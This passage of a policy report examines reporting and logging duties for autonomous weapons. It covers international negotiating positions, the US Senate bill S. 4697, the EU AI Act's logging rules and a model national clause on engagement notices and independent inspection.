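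Counts of the states in favour of new rules measure different things. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 that supported negotiations on a binding instrument, 70 of them parties to the CCW. In October, 163 states backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for negotiations on an instrument. By November, around 100 wanted binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters.

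Khaama Press names the United States, Russia and Israel as the main military powers opposed. Diplomats told the *Guardian*, in a report summarised by RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, that the Russian delegation had deliberately dragged out the discussions, while the Americans looked for a text that everyone could accept but held back from a binding treaty. South Korea, Japan, Türkiye, Britain, France and Germany also preferred a non-binding agreement. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted states to agree a treaty within a year.

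Russia had said in September that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war, and that each state should choose its own form of human control.

The new mandate gives supporters of a reporting duty two years to bring back the sentence on operational logs, but a single state can block its return. A government that doesn't want to wait can put the duty into its own law.

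### American rules and S. 4697

The US directive on autonomous weapons requires a weapon's interface to give operators feedback on the system's status. It also requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Neither rule requires a weapon to report each attack. The directive is also Pentagon policy, so the department can change it without Congress, which it could not do with a statute.

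A separate Pentagon programme on the law of war requires personnel to report incidents that may involve violations. Like the Geneva duty to investigate, it depends on someone noticing that something went wrong.

The U.S. Senate bill S. 4697, referred to the Committee on Armed Services in June 2026, would put much of the directive into law and add to it. Besides requiring the engagement records and status feedback already described, it would have the Pentagon's testing director keep a central repository of operational incidents, weapon failures and unintended behaviour. The repository could show, for example, that three units in different places had each seen a drone attack a lorry carrying pipes.

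Congress would receive reports every six months on "significant operational use" of military AI, with a detailed account of critical incidents, including those that killed or injured civilians. The Pentagon would decide which uses were significant. The reports would be useful to people who write laws and budgets but would come far too slowly for anyone trying to stop a weapon. At 200 engagements a week, the sector in the earlier example would carry out 5,200 between two reports, of which about 260 would be wrong.

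One provision of the bill could remove much of the difficulty with jammed weapons. If an uncrewed platform's communications fail or degrade, it may not choose and attack targets that an authorised operator hasn't already selected. The provision mentions single targets and particular groups, but also whole classes and types, so it is unclear whether selecting a type of target is enough. In the sample record, Operator 22 had limited the drone to missile launchers, but nobody had selected the vehicle it hit, and its link to the operator had been down for more than five minutes. The attack complied with the rule if selecting a type is enough, but not if a person must have selected the individual target.

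The manufacturer of a drone built without a radio could argue that the rule never applies to it, because the drone has no communications to lose. A drafter can prevent this by writing "whenever the weapon is out of contact with its operator".

The bill would exempt mines from its record-keeping requirement, so the Navy would not have to keep engagement records for a weapon like CAPTOR. It would also exempt systems used only against incoming missiles and other munitions, if there is no time for a person to authorise each engagement and no one is likely to die or be seriously injured. Although lack of time is a good reason not to require approval, it is a poor reason to keep no record, since a gun can log its own shots without slowing down.

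The next words of that exemption are "unmanned aircraft systems". Read literally, it covers uncrewed aircraft themselves, though the drafters presumably meant defences against them. An autonomous drone's attack on an unoccupied fuel depot might then need no record if the Pentagon could show that a person had too little time to authorise it. The exemptions don't apply to the section that sets up the incident repository, so a fault in an exempt weapon could still be recorded there.

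The bill's consequences for breaking the rules are unusually strong but somewhat confused. The defence secretary would have to review every system in use within 180 days of the law taking effect. If the secretary couldn't attest that a system complied, the Pentagon would have to stop using it immediately. Yet the same provision requires a justification "for continued use" of that system, and another requires, every six months, the legal case for keeping non-compliant systems in the field. An official who wanted to keep such a weapon could cite both provisions. The bill should state who may grant an exception, and for how long.

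It also falls short of a reporting duty in two ways. It sets no deadline for sending an engagement record to anyone, and it requires only that Pentagon staff with the right clearance be able to audit the system's data. No outside body has a right to see that data, although Congress could ask.

The whistleblower protections partly make up for this. Personnel could raise concerns about military AI with oversight officials, anonymously where appropriate. Many employees at Cruise knew about the dragging, and a safe way for one of them to report it might have mattered more than another form.

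### Time to decide and time to be told

Under S. 4697, tests may examine whether operators have enough time to exercise judgement and reject a machine's recommendation, but the bill sets no minimum. A legislature could set one, for example by requiring five seconds to pass after a recommendation before a person can approve it.

That rule would help only where a person approves each attack or can veto it, because otherwise there is no human decision to delay. It would stop an operator from approving 20 targets in 20 seconds. It wouldn't guarantee a good decision, since even the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide. A reporting duty adds no time before the shot, but it applies whether or not a person made the decision. A weapon that can attack with or without human approval, as Phalanx can, may need both rules.

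### The EU's logging duty

Outside the military, the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 will require "high-risk" AI systems, such as some used in policing and hiring, to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Suppliers and the organisations that use the systems will have to keep any logs they control for at least six months.

The EU AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so an army's attack drones fall outside it, but some of its wording is worth borrowing. For most high-risk systems, it describes only what the logs must make possible, such as spotting risks. For remote biometric identification, which includes searching a crowd for a particular face, it lists what the logs must contain at a minimum, including the period of use, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

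That list suits weapons better than the general wording does, since an inspector can check whether a field is missing. The six-month minimum is too short because investigators may not reach the site of an attack until the war is over.

### A model clause

The following clause was invented for this report as a starting point for a national law. It uses the definitions given so far and would need an annex that lists the fields of an engagement record.

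> 1. Duty. The defence ministry shall field an autonomous weapon only after the weapon, with its current software, has passed a test of its reports. A commander shall order its use only when a named officer is ready to receive the weapon's reports.

This gives the ministry and the commander separate tasks, so neither can shift responsibility to the other. The words "with its current software" are there because an update can change what a system reports, as it did in Feng and colleagues' experiments. S. 4697 similarly requires a new review when a modified weapon's algorithms differ materially from the approved ones.

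> 2. Trigger. The ministry shall ensure that the weapon sends a notice whenever it releases a munition or fires a burst. If the weapon is itself the munition, it shall send the notice when it begins its final dive.

An inspector can compare these events with the ammunition store's figures. The clause avoids words such as "significant" and "incident", which would let a person or software decide that an attack didn't need to be reported.

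> 3. Content. The notice shall give the time, position, software version, target type, confidence score and number of engagements so far. The weapon shall store a full record containing every field in the annex, and the notice shall carry a seal for that record.

All this fits into about 250 bytes, which even the slow underwater link described earlier could send in under a second. The running total shows if a notice is missing, and the seal shows if the record was later changed. The annex is necessary because a general standard leaves too much room for dispute. S. 4697 calls for records "sufficiently detailed" for a review, and a commander and an investigator could disagree for months about whether that includes the camera images.

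> 4. Deadline. The weapon shall send the notice at the moment of the trigger. If the commander has ordered radio silence and recorded the reason, the weapon shall send it at a time or place fixed before launch, and no later than 72 hours after the engagement. The unit shall copy the full record within 24 hours of recovering the weapon.

A person sets any delay in advance, so software cannot extend it on the grounds that the link isn't safe yet. The 72-hour limit is a concession to submarines and long patrols, but survivors of a sunken boat who drift at half a metre a second could be 130 kilometres away by then. The commander therefore has to record a reason for the silence.

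> 5. Recipients. The named officer shall have authority to stop the weapon without permission. Each week the commander shall sign a count of engagements, even if there were none, and send it with the seals to an inspector outside the chain of command. The inspector shall examine records chosen at random and may demand any other record. The minister shall report totals to the legislature every six months. Within 14 days of learning of an engagement that harmed civilians, the minister shall report it to the legislature.

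The weekly count shows whether there was nothing to report or a report is missing. US companies no longer have to file a report for a month without crashes, so the absence of one can mean either that there were no crashes or that the company failed to report them. The inspector has access to the records themselves because Cruise's written summaries left out what its video showed. The 14-day rule is for serious cases that should not wait for the next half-yearly report. The 14 days run from when the minister learns of the harm from any source, including a newspaper.

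An army might accept an inspector who works for its own government and has a security clearance more readily than a foreign one. An international body could hold copies of the seals without seeing the records, as Gubrud and Altmann proposed.

> 6. Exceptions. If a weapon cannot send notices, a commander may use it only where civilians are unlikely to be, or after assigning another sensor to watch the attack. The commander shall record the search area before launch. If a recorder fails while its weapon is defending people against incoming fire, the crew may keep firing but shall log each engagement themselves.

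The exceptions depend on circumstances, whereas S. 4697 exempts whole categories such as mines. A deep-water minefield would qualify for an exception, but a drone searching a city would not unless another sensor was watching. The requirement to record the search area comes from mine law and ensures that some record exists even if every drone sent into the area is lost.

People will argue over what counts as "unlikely". A ministry could reduce these arguments by publishing a test, such as that no one lives in the area and surveillance found no civilian traffic there in the previous 24 hours. Because front lines move, a test based on old maps would be worse than having no test.

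> 7. Consequences. The commander shall explain each missing notice to the inspector within seven days. If the inspector rejects the explanation, the ministry shall suspend all weapons running the same software until the inspector has found the cause. Anyone who knowingly signs a false count, or who alters or destroys a record, commits an offence. No one shall punish an officer for stopping a weapon in good faith.

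Suspension is more effective than a fine, because fining a ministry mostly moves public money from one government account to another. Suspension should not be automatic, or an enemy could ground a whole fleet by jamming its notices. A commander might blame jamming for every missing notice, but the inspector can check that claim against trial results. If a third of notices failed to arrive when testers jammed the drones, and two-thirds are missing from one unit, jamming alone probably doesn't explain the difference, and the inspector should ask what else has changed.
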